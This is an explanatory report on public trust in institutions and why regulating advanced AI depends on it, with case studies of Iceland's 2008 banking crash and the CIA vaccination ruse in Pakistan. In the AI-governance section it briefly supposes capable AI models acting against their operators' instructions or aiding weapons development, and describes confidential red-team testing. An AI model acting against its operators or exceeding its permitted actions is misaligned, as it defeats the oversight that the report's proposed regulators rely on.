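# Institutional trust collapse and the governance of transformative AI

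## What is institutional trust, is it collapsing, and why does governing advanced AI depend on it?

Institutional trust is a person's expectation that an institution, such as a court, a parliament or a drug regulator, will act competently and in the public's interest even when no one is watching it. Few people can test their own drinking water or inspect the aircraft they board, so they leave the job to a public body and rarely think about it. Pollsters have asked about this kind of trust since the 1950s, and scholars have argued since at least the 1970s over whether it is in crisis. The argument matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because governments have started writing rules for the most capable AI systems, whose dangers most people cannot check for themselves.

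### Trust, trustworthiness and legitimacy

The OECD's survey report *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) defines trust as a person's belief that another person or an institution "will act consistently with their expectation of positive behaviour". Philosophers usually describe trust as a three-part relation, in which A trusts B to do X, so trust depends on the task as well as the institution. Somebody can trust the weather service to forecast a storm without trusting the tax office to keep a file private, or trust a health ministry to run hospitals but not to be frank about a vaccine's side effects.

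An institution is trustworthy if it deserves trust, but people can also trust institutions that don't deserve it. People living under authoritarian governments report more trust in them than citizens of established democracies report in theirs, according to *Trust in public institutions*, a brief from the UN's department for economic and social affairs. Some people under authoritarian governments may be afraid to answer honestly, but even sincere answers would not show that these governments deserve more trust, because a censored press keeps people from hearing about failures. In his 2023 talk *AI and Trust*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier similarly argues that people use search engines and shopping sites as if these worked for them, while the companies take money from sellers to steer the results.

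Distrust can be correct. The OECD found that, on average across 33 countries, only 28% of people who named corruption among their country's three biggest problems had high or moderately high trust in the national government, while 56% had little or none. Where officials do take bribes, those who distrust the government are right, and persuading them to trust it more would leave them worse off. The OECD considers swings in trust useful because they give institutions a reason to improve.

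Legitimacy is an authority's right to people's obedience (the normative sense) or people's belief that it has that right (the sociological sense). A driver can think the police are incompetent and still accept their right to stop the car. That acceptance can sustain a government through a long period of low trust, so a poll showing low trust is not by itself evidence that people have stopped recognising the government's authority.

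### How surveys measure trust

Most surveys measure institutional trust with one question. The OECD asks people to rate their trust in the national government from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely), and counts 6 to 10 as high or moderately high, 5 as neutral, and 0 to 4 as low or none. The long-running American series asks how often people trust the government in Washington to do what is right, and analysts count "just about always" and "most of the time" as trust. They count anyone who gives a more guarded answer as distrustful, though a guarded answer is arguably the sensible one about any government.

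Levels from the two series therefore can't be compared, and much smaller differences in method matter too. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters a question almost identical to the American one in May 2026, and 24% gave one of the two trusting answers. When the Pew Research Center asked adults in general the original American question in September 2025, 17% did. The gap probably doesn't reflect a real change in trust, because Napolitan also found 24% in November 2025. Differences in wording and sample seem a likelier explanation.

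A single survey question mainly leaves unclear whom the respondent is judging. Someone asked about "the government" may think of the president, the tax office or the last clerk they dealt with. *Measuring trust in social surveys*, a briefing from the EU-funded research project PERITIA, lists further problems. Response scales lump together mistrust, which is a sceptical attitude, and distrust, which is a belief that the people in charge behave unethically. A regulator can hope to win over a sceptic with evidence, but someone who thinks the regulator is corrupt will discount the evidence too. Answers are also a weak guide to behaviour. In experiments by the economist Edward Glaeser and colleagues, what people said about trusting others poorly predicted whether they acted on that trust, though it did correlate with how trustworthy they were themselves. The philosopher Onora O'Neill reads low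 scores as signs of a "culture of suspicion" that stops well short of an active refusal to rely on anyone. Some researchers therefore look at behaviour directly. UN DESA mentions voter turnout and sales of bottled water, the latter a hint of what people think of the public supply.

Still, the polls are useful. PERITIA's researchers asked separate questions about parts of trust, such as competence and shared values, but the answers were so closely correlated that a single combined scale measured trust best. *The accuracy of measures of institutional trust in household surveys*, an OECD working paper, reports that reliability (whether repeated measurement gives consistent results) is easier to test than validity (whether the answers track real trust). So the trend in one series that keeps the same wording and the same kind of sample deserves more weight than the level in any one year.

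### Is trust falling?

Political scientist Viktor Valgarðsson and colleagues have done the most to settle whether institutional trust is collapsing. In 2025 they published an analysis of 3,377 surveys from 143 countries, covering 1958 to 2019 and more than five million respondents, according to the University of Southampton's *Democracy in crisis* (2025), a summary for general readers. Earlier researchers had disagreed partly because some studied trust in parliaments and others studied trust in the police. Valgarðsson's team separated representative institutions (parliaments, governments and parties) from implementing institutions, which carry out decisions (such as the civil service, the courts and the police).

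Polls from 50 projects cannot be compared directly because their wording and answer options differ. The team first reduced every answer to trusting or not trusting. They then treated the true level of trust in each country and year as a hidden quantity and each survey result as a noisy measurement of it, allowing for some questions always drawing more trusting answers than others. A statistical model estimated the path of trust over time that best fits all the survey results, with an uncertainty range. For the global trend, they used only the 89 countries that had been democracies for most of the period, and they checked the result with two other methods.

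In a simple regression, trust in parliament fell by about 0.29 percentage points a year between 1990 and 2019, or eight or nine points in total, and trust in government fell by about seven. Trust in the police rose by about 13 points and trust in the civil service by about five, while the legal system showed no clear trend. The other methods agree on the direction of these changes, but one gives a much steeper fall for parliament, from 52.5% to 34.5%, so the direction is more certain than the size.

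Trust in parliament declined in 36 democracies, among them France, Brazil, South Korea and the United States, and rose in only six: Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, Ecuador and New Zealand. In most of the other countries it fluctuated without a trend, and the uncertainty bands for early and late years often overlap. In Latin America trust rose until the early 2010s and then dropped sharply. Trust is therefore not collapsing everywhere, since the decline is gradual on average and trust in the police has risen.

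An AI regulator would be an implementing institution, like the police and the civil service, but it may not be trusted as much as they are. The OECD found that people's trust in the civil service depends heavily on their experience of everyday services, while trust in the national government is associated with how people judge its decisions on complex, long-term matters. An AI regulator would not provide everyday services such as issuing passports or registering births, so the public would know it almost only through complex decisions, which many people rate worse than the government's daily dealings with them.

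The OECD's own survey is the best comparable evidence for the years after 2019. In late 2025, 40% of people across the 33 participating members had high or moderately high trust in their national government, and 43% had little or none. In the countries with data for all three rounds, the share with high or moderately high trust fell from 43.2% in 2021 to 40.8% in 2023, then rose to 42.7% in 2025. The title of the OECD's press summary, *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026), is a fair description.

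The United States looks worse. Bell (2025), in *Public Trust in Government*, brings together the readings of the "do what is right" question since the National Election Study, an academic survey, first asked it. A selection:

| Date | Pollster | Trust the government in Washington always or most of the time |
|---|---|---|
| December 1958 | National Election Study | 73% |
| October 1964 | National Election Study | 77% |
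| October 1972 | National Election Study | 53% |
| December 1974 | National Election Study | 36% |
| October 1980 | National Election Study | 25% |
| November 1985 | CBS/New York Times | 49% |
| June 1994 | Gallup | 17% |
| October 2001 | Gallup | 60% |
| October 2011 | CBS/New York Times | 10% |
| May 2024 | Pew | 22% |
| September 2025 | Pew | 17% |

Most of the decline dates from the Vietnam War, the Watergate scandal and the economic troubles of the 1970s. Trust recovered twice, in the 1980s and again from the late 1990s to 2001, but the smoothed average has never reached 30% since 2007. Newer polls with different questions show no sign of recovery. *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths* (Jones, 2026) reports that Gallup found trust in all three branches of the federal government at record lows in September 2026. According to the release text carried by Targeted News Service,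 33% of adults had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the executive branch, and 28% did in the legislature. Gallup's *U.S. Trust in Government Depends Upon Party Control* reports that as recently as 2012, majorities trusted every part of the federal government that Gallup asks about except the legislature.

Trust differs sharply by party, which matters for regulation and isn't visible in the national averages. According to Bell's figures, Democrats' trust fell from 35% to 9% between May 2024 and September 2025, while Republicans' rose from 11% to 26%. The presidency changed hands in that period, yet the national figure moved by only five points. Trust in information from federal agencies shifted in the same way. AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre, found that 49% of Republicans trusted this information at least moderately, up from 26% in 2024, while the share of Democrats fell from 72%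 to 41%. If an American agency published warnings about AI, which party's supporters were more likely to believe them could therefore depend on who was president.

Americans also judge particular bodies quite differently from "the government". *How Americans View Federal Agencies* (Atske, 2026) reports that in autumn 2026 they viewed eight of 12 federal agencies more favourably than not. The National Weather Service was rated 72% favourable to 13% unfavourable, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (the public health agency) 47% to 39%, and the tax service 37% to 46%. Favourability is a looser idea than trust, but the spread is too wide to ignore. People also seem to trust government more when it is closer to them. *Americans are losing faith in their fellow voters* (Scribner, 2026) gives Gallup figures showing that 67% trust their local government and 55% their state government,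 against 42% for politicians who hold or seek office. A new AI agency might start out more like the weather service or more like the tax service, and lawmakers can't tell which from the national trust figure.

### Slow decline and sudden collapse

Trust collapse means a large fall in institutional trust within months or a few years, set off by an identifiable event. Most of the figures above don't fit this definition. A loss of 0.29 points a year is too small to notice from one year to the next, and it has no single cause that an inquiry could name. The 17-point fall in the United States between 1972 and 1974, the years of Watergate, does fit, as does the fall in Iceland after its banks crashed in 2008. Greece is harder to classify. The share of Greeks who tended to trust their government fell from more than half in 2004 to 7% in 2012, but the decline began years before the debt crisis that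 completed it.

Averages across many countries and years are poor at revealing collapses, because a sharp fall in one country is lost among 88 others. The difference between slow decline and collapse still matters, because a slow decline gives lawmakers time to build a regulator that needs less trust, for instance by opening its work to outside inspection. In a collapse, they may have to issue orders in the same month that people stop believing them.

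Trust can also jump in an emergency. In the American series it rose from 31% in January 2001 to 60% just after the September 11 attacks, though Gallup's own figure had fallen from 60% to 44% by June 2002. UN DESA describes a similar rise in the first half of 2020, as Covid-19 spread, and a return to earlier levels soon afterwards. An AI disaster could also raise trust at first if people saw the government as their protector, but a collapse seems more likely if they thought officials had known of the danger and kept quiet.

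### Why governing advanced AI depends on trust

Transformative AI is AI able to change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Much of the case for regulating today's most capable models is that they or their successors might do this, and that they could cause harm along the way, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or by acting against their operators' instructions.

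Schneier explains in a talk that people trust friends because they know them, but that this does not work with millions of strangers. Laws and security technology instead make strangers and companies behave predictably, which Schneier calls social trust. A diner does not need to know the cook, because the kitchen has to follow health codes. Schneier wants governments to do the same for AI by regulating the companies that build and control it, and argues that the market will not do this on its own.

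The argument assumes that people trust the government's rules, but that trust is harder to establish for AI than for restaurants. Decades of safe meals and flights give even people who despise the government reason to trust health codes and aviation rules. Rules against the worst AI dangers have no such record. Those dangers may be rare or slow to appear, so a lack of disasters wouldn't show whether the regulator was good or lucky. Trust in the developers can't substitute for trust in the regulator either. In July 2026, Americans' confidence in big technology companies was at a new low, and their average confidence in 14 core institutions was 27%, according to Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low*.

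How much public trust AI governance requires depends on the measure. A vaccination campaign needs millions of people to take part, whereas only a few companies can train the most capable models, and a state can compel those companies and inspect their data centres even if the public distrusts it. But voters decide whether the law authorising this passes and whether it survives the next election, and some measures do need large numbers of people to act. This section therefore considers five of the most common proposals separately.

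Licensing would forbid a company to train or release a powerful model without a permit. Officials would examine its security, test results and emergency plans before granting one. The public would see only the permit, so it would have to trust that the criteria track real danger, that the officials understood what they read, and that they would have refused a rich applicant. Many people doubt the last of these. Across the OECD, only 32% think their government would be likely to refuse a corporation's demand for a policy that could harm society. People may also distrust refusals, because keeping out a reckless newcomer protects established firms from competition. Licensing depends on developers applying and disclosing what they know, courts upholding refusals, and foreign governments setting similar terms so that companies can't avoid the rules by training abroad.

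A training compute threshold applies the law to any model whose training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act of 2024 set one at 10^25 operations. A US executive order of 2023 set a reporting threshold at 10^26, but the next president revoked the order in January 2025. A threshold is the least demanding of the five in one respect, because a number is harder to bend than an official's judgement and outsiders can argue about it in public. They still have to accept the experts' word that compute is a fair stand-in for danger, which becomes less true as better methods produce more capable models from the same number of operations. They also have to accept that companies count honestly. The cooperation of chip makers and large data centre operators matters here because their sales and electricity records would let officials catch a false count.

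Confidential safety tests require much more trust. Testers from a government body or a private one try to get a model to do dangerous things, such as planning an attack on a computer network, and report to the regulator. There are good reasons for this secrecy, since a published account of how a model helped to design a pathogen would itself be dangerous, and companies will not hand over trade secrets that might leak. But the public is told only that a model passed and cannot see the questions, the answers or the pass mark. People have to trust that the testers are skilled and independent of the company, and that somebody would act on a bad result. The testers in turn depend on the developer to give them access to the model, including versions without the safeguards in the public release, and to be honest that the model they tested is the one it will release.

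Incident reporting depends on large numbers of ordinary people. Developers, and perhaps hospitals, banks and other users, would have to tell an agency when an AI system causes harm or nearly does, so that others can learn of the fault before it spreads. The first person to notice will often be an engineer or a nurse, who has to decide whether a report will do any good and whether it could get them fired. People who don't trust the agency to act won't report, so it will see fewer incidents than occurred. The rest of the public has to trust that few reports mean few incidents. Americans are not inclined to take an agency's word for that. AP-NORC found that only 16% have a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal information about health care, down from 26% in 2024.

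An emergency halt is an order to stop training a model or to withdraw one already in use. Officials would probably have to issue it before they could prove the danger, perhaps on evidence they could not publish, so the public would have to believe both that the threat was real and that the government was not using it as a pretext to silence a critic or help a favoured company. About half of people in the OECD (51%) think it likely that their institutions would be ready to protect lives in a large-scale emergency, which is a better starting point than most of the other figures. But withdrawing a model would take away something that people and businesses use every day, and they would notice that loss at once but never see a disaster that the halt prevented. Developers and data centre operators would also have to switch the systems off, and other governments would have to order the same halt,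 or the model would keep running abroad. If the developer has already published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone may hold a copy, and the halt depends largely on users believing the warning and stopping.

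## How does a financial crisis destroy trust, and how long does recovery take?

Iceland's banking crash of October 2008 is one of the best-documented cases of trust collapse, because Gallup Iceland had surveyed people's trust in institutions since 1993 and continued after the crash. The country had about 320,000 people, and Transparency International had ranked it the least corrupt in the world in 2005 and 2006. The share of Icelanders with a lot of trust in their parliament, the Althingi, fell from 43% in February 2008 to 13% a year later, and it has still not returned to its earlier level.

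### The crash and its aftermath

Iceland's three largest banks, which made up about 85% of its banking system, failed within days of one another (Erlingsson, Linde and Öhrvall, *Crash in economy, crash in confidence*, 2013). The banks' assets had grown to roughly ten times the country's annual output, so the state could not rescue them. The currency fell, public debt rose sharply, and unemployment climbed to levels unprecedented in modern Iceland.

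The public also learned that insiders had known more than they admitted. A working group appointed by the prime minister discussed this in *Efling trausts á stjórnmálum og stjórnsýslu* (2018), a report on how to strengthen trust in politics and administration. It found that politicians and financial specialists who could see the danger had concentrated on persuading everyone else that the trouble would pass. The group considered this understandable because insiders feared that frankness would make matters worse, and a warning about a bank can indeed start a run that makes it fail. But it concluded that such insincerity deeply damages trust when people discover it. An AI regulator that learned of a danger in confidence might face much the same choice between warning the public and reassuring it.

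Crowds gathered outside parliament banging pots and pans. Riots followed in January 2009, and the governing coalition resigned. According to the working group, the most active protesters were mainly ordinary citizens who thought the government had broken an unwritten social contract, not necessarily those who had lost the most money.

Parliament set up an independent Special Investigation Commission to find out what had gone wrong. Its thorough report, published in April 2010, blamed the government, the Central Bank and the Financial Supervisory Authority (the bank regulator) for negligence, and named individual politicians and officials. Polls had shown that a large majority wanted ministers prosecuted but that few expected it to happen. Parliament then charged only one minister, the former prime minister Geir Haarde. The working group reports that a majority now opposed charging one minister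 alone, and that the decision lowered trust in parliament. A special court convicted Haarde on one lesser count in 2012 and imposed no punishment.

Iceland borrowed about $2.1 billion from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in November 2008. The Fund's staff reviewed the government's policies before releasing each instalment, which gave foreign lenders outside confirmation that the country was keeping to its plan. But the Fund did not reassure Icelanders. *Traust til Alþjóða gjaldeyrissjóðsins fer þverrandi* (2009), a release from the polling company MMR, reports that the share of people with a lot of trust in the Fund fell from 17.8% in December 2008 to 5.5% in September 2009. The question was about the Fund itself, not its programme, but the result suggests that international inspectors may not make a distrusted AI regulator credible at home. They may do more to convince other governments.

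The Icesave dispute set voters against parliament. Icesave was an online savings account that one of the failed banks had offered in Britain and the Netherlands. The British and Dutch governments compensated their own savers and asked Iceland to repay nearly €4 billion. Parliament agreed to terms, protesters returned to the square outside, and the president refused to sign the law. More than 90% of voters rejected it in a referendum in March 2010. Parliament passed softer terms, and in April 2011 voters rejected those too. In January 2013 the court of the European Free Trade Association ruled that Iceland had not broken its obligations, which supported those who had distrusted parliament's judgement on Icesave.

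Reformers hoped that a new constitution would restore trust. Voters elected 25 citizens to draft one, but the Supreme Court annulled the election on technical grounds, so parliament appointed the winners as a council instead. In October 2012, about two-thirds of those who voted in an advisory referendum wanted the council's draft as the basis for a new constitution. Parliament let the bill lapse before the 2013 election. Vilhelmsdóttir and Kristinsson (2018), in *Political trust in Iceland*, write that the coalition lacked the support, time and policy-making resources to finish its big reforms. Reformers still see such changes as the way to restore trust, while critics see them as a threat to stable government. Because the bill never became law, polls can't show which side is right.

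### Which institutions lost trust and which recovered

MMR asked about 15 institutions in all three polls of the crash's first year. These are the shares of people who had a lot of trust in some of them:

| Institution | December 2008 | May 2009 | September 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 75.7% | 76.9% | 80.9% |
| University of Iceland | 76.7% | 77.4% | 69.7% |
| Government | 19.2% | 23.7% | 21.9% |
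| Parliament | 17.7% | 20.0% | 18.0% |
| Central Bank | 9.8% | 15.5% | 13.0% |
| Financial Supervisory Authority | 5.0% | 5.8% | 6.2% |
| IMF | 17.8% | 11.9% | 5.5% |
| Banks | 5.0% | 5.7% | 2.9% |

The most important row for AI governance is the one for the Financial Supervisory Authority. People trusted this bank regulator about as little as the banks, although the usual summary of the Icelandic case is that implementing institutions, such as the police, came through well. MMR has no figure for the regulator from before the crash, so nobody can say how far trust in it fell, but 80% of people had little trust in it in December 2008, which is hard to explain without the crash. An AI regulator would resemble this body far more than the police, because people would judge it mainly by whether it had prevented the disaster it existed to prevent.

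Surveys that cover only the older institutions are more reassuring. Vilhelmsdóttir and Kristinsson compare the European Values Study's Icelandic results from 1999–2000 with those from 2009–10. Confidence in parliament fell from 72% to 40%, while average confidence in the other Nordic parliaments rose from 47% to 60%. Confidence in Iceland's courts fell from 74% to 68%, but it rose from 56% to 61% for the civil service and from 83% to 93% for the police. Gallup's figure for parliament in early 2009 was much lower, at 13%, probably in large part because Gallup offers a neutral middle answer and the Values Study does not. Vilhelmsdóttir and Kristinsson interpret the results as anger at politicians who had performed badly, not a crisis of legitimacy, since Icelanders kept their confidence in the rest of the state.

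The table below shows trust in parliament in Gallup's polls. The figures up to 2017 come from Vilhelmsdóttir and Kristinsson's article. The political scientist Ólafur Harðarson gave Nordic Labour Journal the figures for 2018 to 2021, some of them rounded, for its 2021 article *Iceland*. The last two figures come from Gallup Iceland's *Traust til stofnana* (2026).

| Year | A lot of trust in parliament | Circumstances |
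|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 43% | Eight months before the crash |
| 2009 | 13% | Four months after it |
| 2012 | 11% | Economy growing again |
| 2017 | 22% | Output per person above its pre-crash level |
| 2018 | Almost 30% | |
| 2019 | Below 20% | After a recording of MPs insulting colleagues in a bar |
| 2021 | Over 30% | Covid-19 pandemic |
| 2025 | 34% | |
| 2026 | 35% | |

Parliament took 17 years to regain 22 of the 30 percentage points of trust it lost. Trust in the banks fell from 40% to 4% and has since recovered to 21%, less than half of the loss. Trust in the police was high after the crash but has since fallen, from 85% in Gallup's 2012 data, reported in *Trust in a crisis* (Bjarnason, 2014), to 69% in February 2026.

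*Public Trust in Institutions in Pre- and Post-Crisis Iceland (I)* (Johnsen and Sigurgeirsdóttir, 2018) compares the loss and recovery of trust to taking the lift down and the stairs back up. It uses Gallup's figures for 15 offices and institutions. Trust fell in all of them except law enforcement, and none of the others had returned to its earlier level nearly a decade later. These findings are bleaker than the Values Study's, though the two studies cover different bodies and dates.

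Trust in Iceland's institutions has not recovered steadily, and recovery need not be slow. Trust in the presidency rose the most, because a new president was elected, but replacing one person is much easier than repairing a parliament's reputation. Gallup Iceland's *Málefni þjóðkirkjunnar* (2025) put trust in the national church at 47%, almost the same as before the crash, up from a low of 28% two years earlier. An institution can apparently regain trust within two years even after failing to do so for fifteen. But a government that suffered a collapse like Iceland's while setting up an AI regulator shouldn't count on such a quick recovery, and would probably have to do without much of the lost trust for the regulator's first ten years.

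### Why trust did not follow the economy

One explanation of political trust is that people trust governments that deliver good results. This explains the fall in trust after the crash well. It also fits Iceland's earlier history, since trust in politicians sank during the recession of the early 1990s and climbed to 38% in 2003, after years of growth. But it fits the years after 2011 much less well. By 2017 Icelanders were richer on average than before the crash and had full employment, but only about half as many of them trusted parliament.

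The rival, political explanation is that people trust a government more when they feel their own side is in charge, and the crash weakened that feeling. Four parties together used to win over 90% of the vote, according to Harðarson, but they won only 65% in 2016 and 2017. By then voters had more parties to choose from, and governments kept breaking up before their terms ended.

Vilhelmsdóttir and Kristinsson tested the two explanations against each other with the Icelandic part of the European Social Survey, which interviews a new random sample in each round. They added up each person's trust in parliament, parties and politicians into a score from 0 to 30, then estimated how closely that score was linked to satisfaction with the economy and to feeling close to a governing party, holding age, sex and education constant.

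| Survey round | 2004 | 2012 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust score (0–30) | 15.8 | 11.6 | 13.6 |
| Average satisfaction with the economy (0–10) | 6.3 | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| Link between trust and satisfaction with the economy | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Link between trust and feeling close to a governing party | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The links are standardised coefficients, so a value of 0.33 means that someone one standard deviation more satisfied than average scores a third of a standard deviation higher on trust. By 2016 satisfaction with the economy had made up about four-fifths of its fall, but trust had made up only about half. The economy's link with trust was stronger than before the crash, but the extra trust that people used to give a government run by their own party had nearly vanished.

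Vilhelmsdóttir's (2020) doctoral thesis, also called *Political Trust in Iceland*, tested five groups of explanations, including social trust and the fairness of official procedures. Satisfaction with the economy was again the strongest predictor overall. Closeness to a governing party was the only predictor whose effect changed significantly between the three rounds. She concludes that the political aftermath has done longer-lasting damage to trust than the recession.

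I'd put the case for the political explanation at "probably right but incomplete".

The regressions include only people who named a party they felt close to (260 of 752 respondents in 2012), so they leave out the people most likely to have given up on politics. The causation could also run the other way. The working group pointed out that nobody had explained why Icelanders drifted away from their parties, and suggested that distrust of politics might be a reason.

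The 2013 election, however, does not fit the performance explanation well. In that year's election study, 54% of voters thought the government had handled the crisis well, and only 23% thought the opposition would have done better. The governing parties' share of the vote still fell from 51.5% to 23.8%. Personal experience probably mattered too. In 2004 older people were more trusting than younger ones, but in 2012 and 2016 trust was lowest among those aged about 40 to 60, roughly the generation that the crash had left deepest in debt.

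The crash may also have damaged politicians' reputation for honesty, which economic growth does little to restore. Erlingsson and colleagues found that after the crash, people's beliefs about corruption became the most important determinant of their support for the political system. Valgarðsson and Sigurgeirsdóttir (2023), in *Segðu satt* ("Tell the truth"), looked for a similar pattern in yearly surveys from 2020 to 2023. People who cared most about politicians' integrity trusted MPs less than people who cared most about competence, after allowing for party choice and background. In 2023 the public's emphasis moved from competence to integrity, and trust fell back to roughly its pre-pandemic level. Valgarðsson and Sigurgeirsdóttir acknowledge that the test is indirect, because it compares what people want from politicians with how much they trust them and does not measure whether people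 think politicians are honest.

The ups and downs since 2017 fit this account better than a purely economic one. Trust dropped after the bar recording, in a prosperous year. It had already dropped in 2018, from 29% to 17% between two comparable polls of trust in politicians, after journalists revealed how much some MPs were claiming for driving. Then it rose during the pandemic, when the economy was shrinking. Harðarson notes that ministers let the chief epidemiologist and other officials speak to the public in their place and followed the scientific advice almost exactly. Some of that rise was surely the usual rallying that emergencies produce. OECD figures for late 2023 show that 36% of Icelanders trusted their national government, slightly below the average of 39%.

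The working group doubted that restoring trust to its pre-crash level was a realistic goal. It thought trust might have been unnaturally high before 2008, and that Icelanders had since become quicker to protest. If the earlier trust rested partly on not knowing how the banks and their supervisors worked, some of the lasting loss is a correction to trust that was too high.

### Is Iceland typical?

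Algan, Guriev and colleagues (2017), in *The European Trust Crisis and the Rise of Populism*, studied the effects of the same financial crisis across 26 European countries, including Iceland. They compared more than 200 regions instead of whole countries, and asked whether trust and votes changed more where unemployment rose more. Comparing each region with its own past removes the influence of anything that stays fixed, such as political traditions.

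Each additional percentage-point rise in a region's unemployment was associated with a rise of about one point in the vote share of anti-establishment parties (far-right, radical-left, populist or Eurosceptic). These parties' average vote share rose from 25% before the crisis to 32% after it. The rise in unemployment mattered more than its level. The link was strongest in southern Europe and weak in the north and centre. Without the quarter of regions where unemployment rose most, the estimate fell to about half a point and was no longer statistically significant. The effect therefore seems limited to severe crises, and an ordinary recession may have little effect on the vote.

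This correlation could still have another cause, so Algan and colleagues also used an instrumental variable, a factor that shifts unemployment but should not affect votes in any other way. They chose the share of construction in each region's economy before the crisis, since regions that had built the most lost the most jobs when the property boom ended. They estimated that an extra percentage point of unemployment raised the anti-establishment vote by two to four points. The larger figure calls for some caution because a building boom might lower trust directly if, for instance, voters came to believe that lenders and politicians had been too close, as many Icelanders did after their own boom. Algan and colleagues think corruption is unlikely to matter much as an alternative route, but they can't rule it out.

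The results for trust resemble Iceland's. Rising unemployment went with falling trust in national parliaments and the European Parliament, and with more distrust of the courts, but not with any change in trust in the police. Its link with trust in other people was weak. Trust fell much further in Iceland, though. On a scale from 0 to 1, average European trust in national parliaments went from 0.45 before the crisis to 0.42 after it, and trust in the police rose from 0.59 to 0.61. Vilhelmsdóttir and Kristinsson's Icelandic scores, which come from the same survey, fell from 0.53 to 0.39. Southern Europe had a similar fall, with trust in the European Parliament dropping from 0.51 to 0.37, so Iceland's pattern was ordinary for a country that the crisis hit hard. The European average probably understates the damage, because the survey's latest rounds did not include Greece or Italy.

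Algan and colleagues also suggest why trust might recover more slowly than it falls. They cite psychological research showing that people feel economic losses more keenly than gains of the same size, and they find a similar pattern in how unemployment relates to political attitudes. A recovery would then restore less trust than the crisis destroyed, even with honest politicians and stable parties. However, their trust data end in 2014, when unemployment in Greece and Spain was still above 20%, so they cover the fall but almost none of the recovery.

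## How does a scandal change what people will accept from regulators?

Iceland's polls recorded what people said about their institutions after the crash, but not whether they treated inspectors or doctors differently. Some scandals leave better records of behaviour, such as vaccination cards, supermarket bans and the dates when foreign authorities grounded an aircraft. Three of the four scandals below left such records, and the fourth, in the Netherlands, directly involved an algorithm.

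### The vaccination ruse in Pakistan

In 2010 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and wanted proof before sending soldiers into an allied country. It recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis B vaccination drive, hoping to collect DNA from children in the compound to compare with that of bin Laden's dead sister. The health workers Afridi hired did not know the purpose of the drive, which Pakistan's health authorities had not agreed to. The team began in a poor part of town to look authentic, then moved to the suburb where the compound was. American forces killed bin Laden in May 2011. The Guardian exposed the ruse that July, in a report that Common Dreams (2011) reprinted.

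The vaccine was, as far as anyone knows, safe. But Islamist militants had claimed for years that vaccination was a Western plot to sterilise Muslims, and the ruse gave them a real example of a vaccinator working for the CIA. A Taliban religious edict of June 2012 cited Afridi's case as evidence that polio workers could be spies.

Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2022), in *In Vaccines We Trust?*, estimated how much the scandal reduced vaccination rates using a method called difference-in-differences. They measured how much the rate changed after July 2011 in districts that sympathised with the Taliban, then subtracted the change over the same period in districts that didn't. To take invented numbers, if the rate fell from 45% to 35% in the sympathetic districts and from 45% to 43% in the others, the estimate would be a fall of eight percentage points. Comparing only the rates before and after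 July 2011 would mix the scandal's effect with everything else that changed in Pakistan that year, and comparing only the two groups of districts would mix it with every other difference between them.

The data came from a government household survey covering about 18,800 children born between January 2010 and July 2012. Most Pakistani children who get a first polio dose get it within three months of birth. Parents of a child born after July 2011 therefore made the decision with the news already out, while parents of a child born before March 2011 had mostly made it already. The main estimate leaves out the children born in between. As a measure of sympathy with the Taliban, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann used the vote share of a coalition of Islamist parties in the 2008 election. They counted a child as vaccinated only if the interviewer saw the dose on the child's vaccination card, because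 parents' memories are unreliable. In simplified form, their equation is:

vaccinated = β × (born after the disclosure × Islamist vote share) + district effect + birth-month effect + age effect + other controls

The district effect controls for permanent differences between districts, and the birth-month effect controls for changes that affected the whole country at once. The coefficient β measures how much further vaccination fell where Islamist parties were stronger.

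Vaccination rates fell by 23% to 39% in districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support, relative to districts at the 10th. Because only 42% of the children in the main comparison had a card showing a first polio dose, a fall of a quarter would be about ten percentage points.

The estimate assumes that, without the scandal, vaccination rates would have followed parallel paths in both kinds of district. Nobody can observe that, but the gap between the districts shows no trend among children born too early for the news to matter, as the assumption predicts. The method also can't detect a loss of confidence that was equally large everywhere, because the birth-month effect absorbs it. Any such loss was probably small, since rates in the least Islamist quarter of districts hardly changed.

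The fall in vaccination doesn't seem to be explained by vaccinators no longer coming. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann checked official records of polio drives and found no difference between more and less Islamist districts in how the number and size of drives changed. Parents in the more Islamist districts also became less likely to take a sick child to a qualified doctor, and more likely to use spiritual healers or other informal help. Vaccination fell more for girls, who were the main subject of the sterilisation rumour.

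The propaganda seems to have reduced vaccination more than the news itself did. Vaccination fell most where people relied on religious leaders, relatives and word of mouth. If the news alone had put parents off, the largest drop should have been where people followed Pakistan's newspapers and television, which covered the ruse widely. This evidence is weaker than the main estimate because the survey of media habits dates from 2013, after the disclosure.

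The ruse is harder to blame for the return of polio itself. After the disclosure, a district one standard deviation higher in Islamist support had about 0.8 extra cases a year, against an average of 0.9. But the survey did not cover the tribal areas on the Afghan border, where more than half of Pakistan's cases in the mid-2010s occurred. Kennedy, in *Pakistan, Polio and the CIA*, points to American drone strikes there as another cause, since people suspected vaccinators of gathering intelligence for them. Strikes peaked at 128 in 2010, and polio cases reached 198 the following year. Cases then fell along with the strikes, but rose again to 306 in 2014, after militants had banned vaccination until the strikes stopped. More than 3.5 million children went unvaccinated because of the boycott and related disruption. *Eradicating polio in Pakistan* cites a survey in which 25% of residents of the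 tribal areas trusted vaccinators, against 61% in low-conflict areas, but conflict alone could explain much of that gap.

The violence has mixed causes too. In *Collateral damage from violent incidents*, Badizadegan and Thompson (2025) identified 362 violent incidents connected with polio vaccination worldwide between 1998 and 2024. Pakistan accounted for 497 of the 717 deaths and injuries. The numbers there rose substantially after the ruse, but they also cite militancy, propaganda and vaccine bans.

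Some of the lost confidence returned fairly quickly. From mid-2012 vaccinators worked with local clerics and carried religious rulings in favour of vaccination, on paper and as videos on their phones. The effect is smaller for children born after that date, and Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann suggest the clerics' involvement as a possible explanation. Refusal has not gone away. *A critical overview of the recent resurgence of polio in Pakistan* cites a UNICEF survey in which up to 23% of parents in high-risk districts had refused polio drops at least once.

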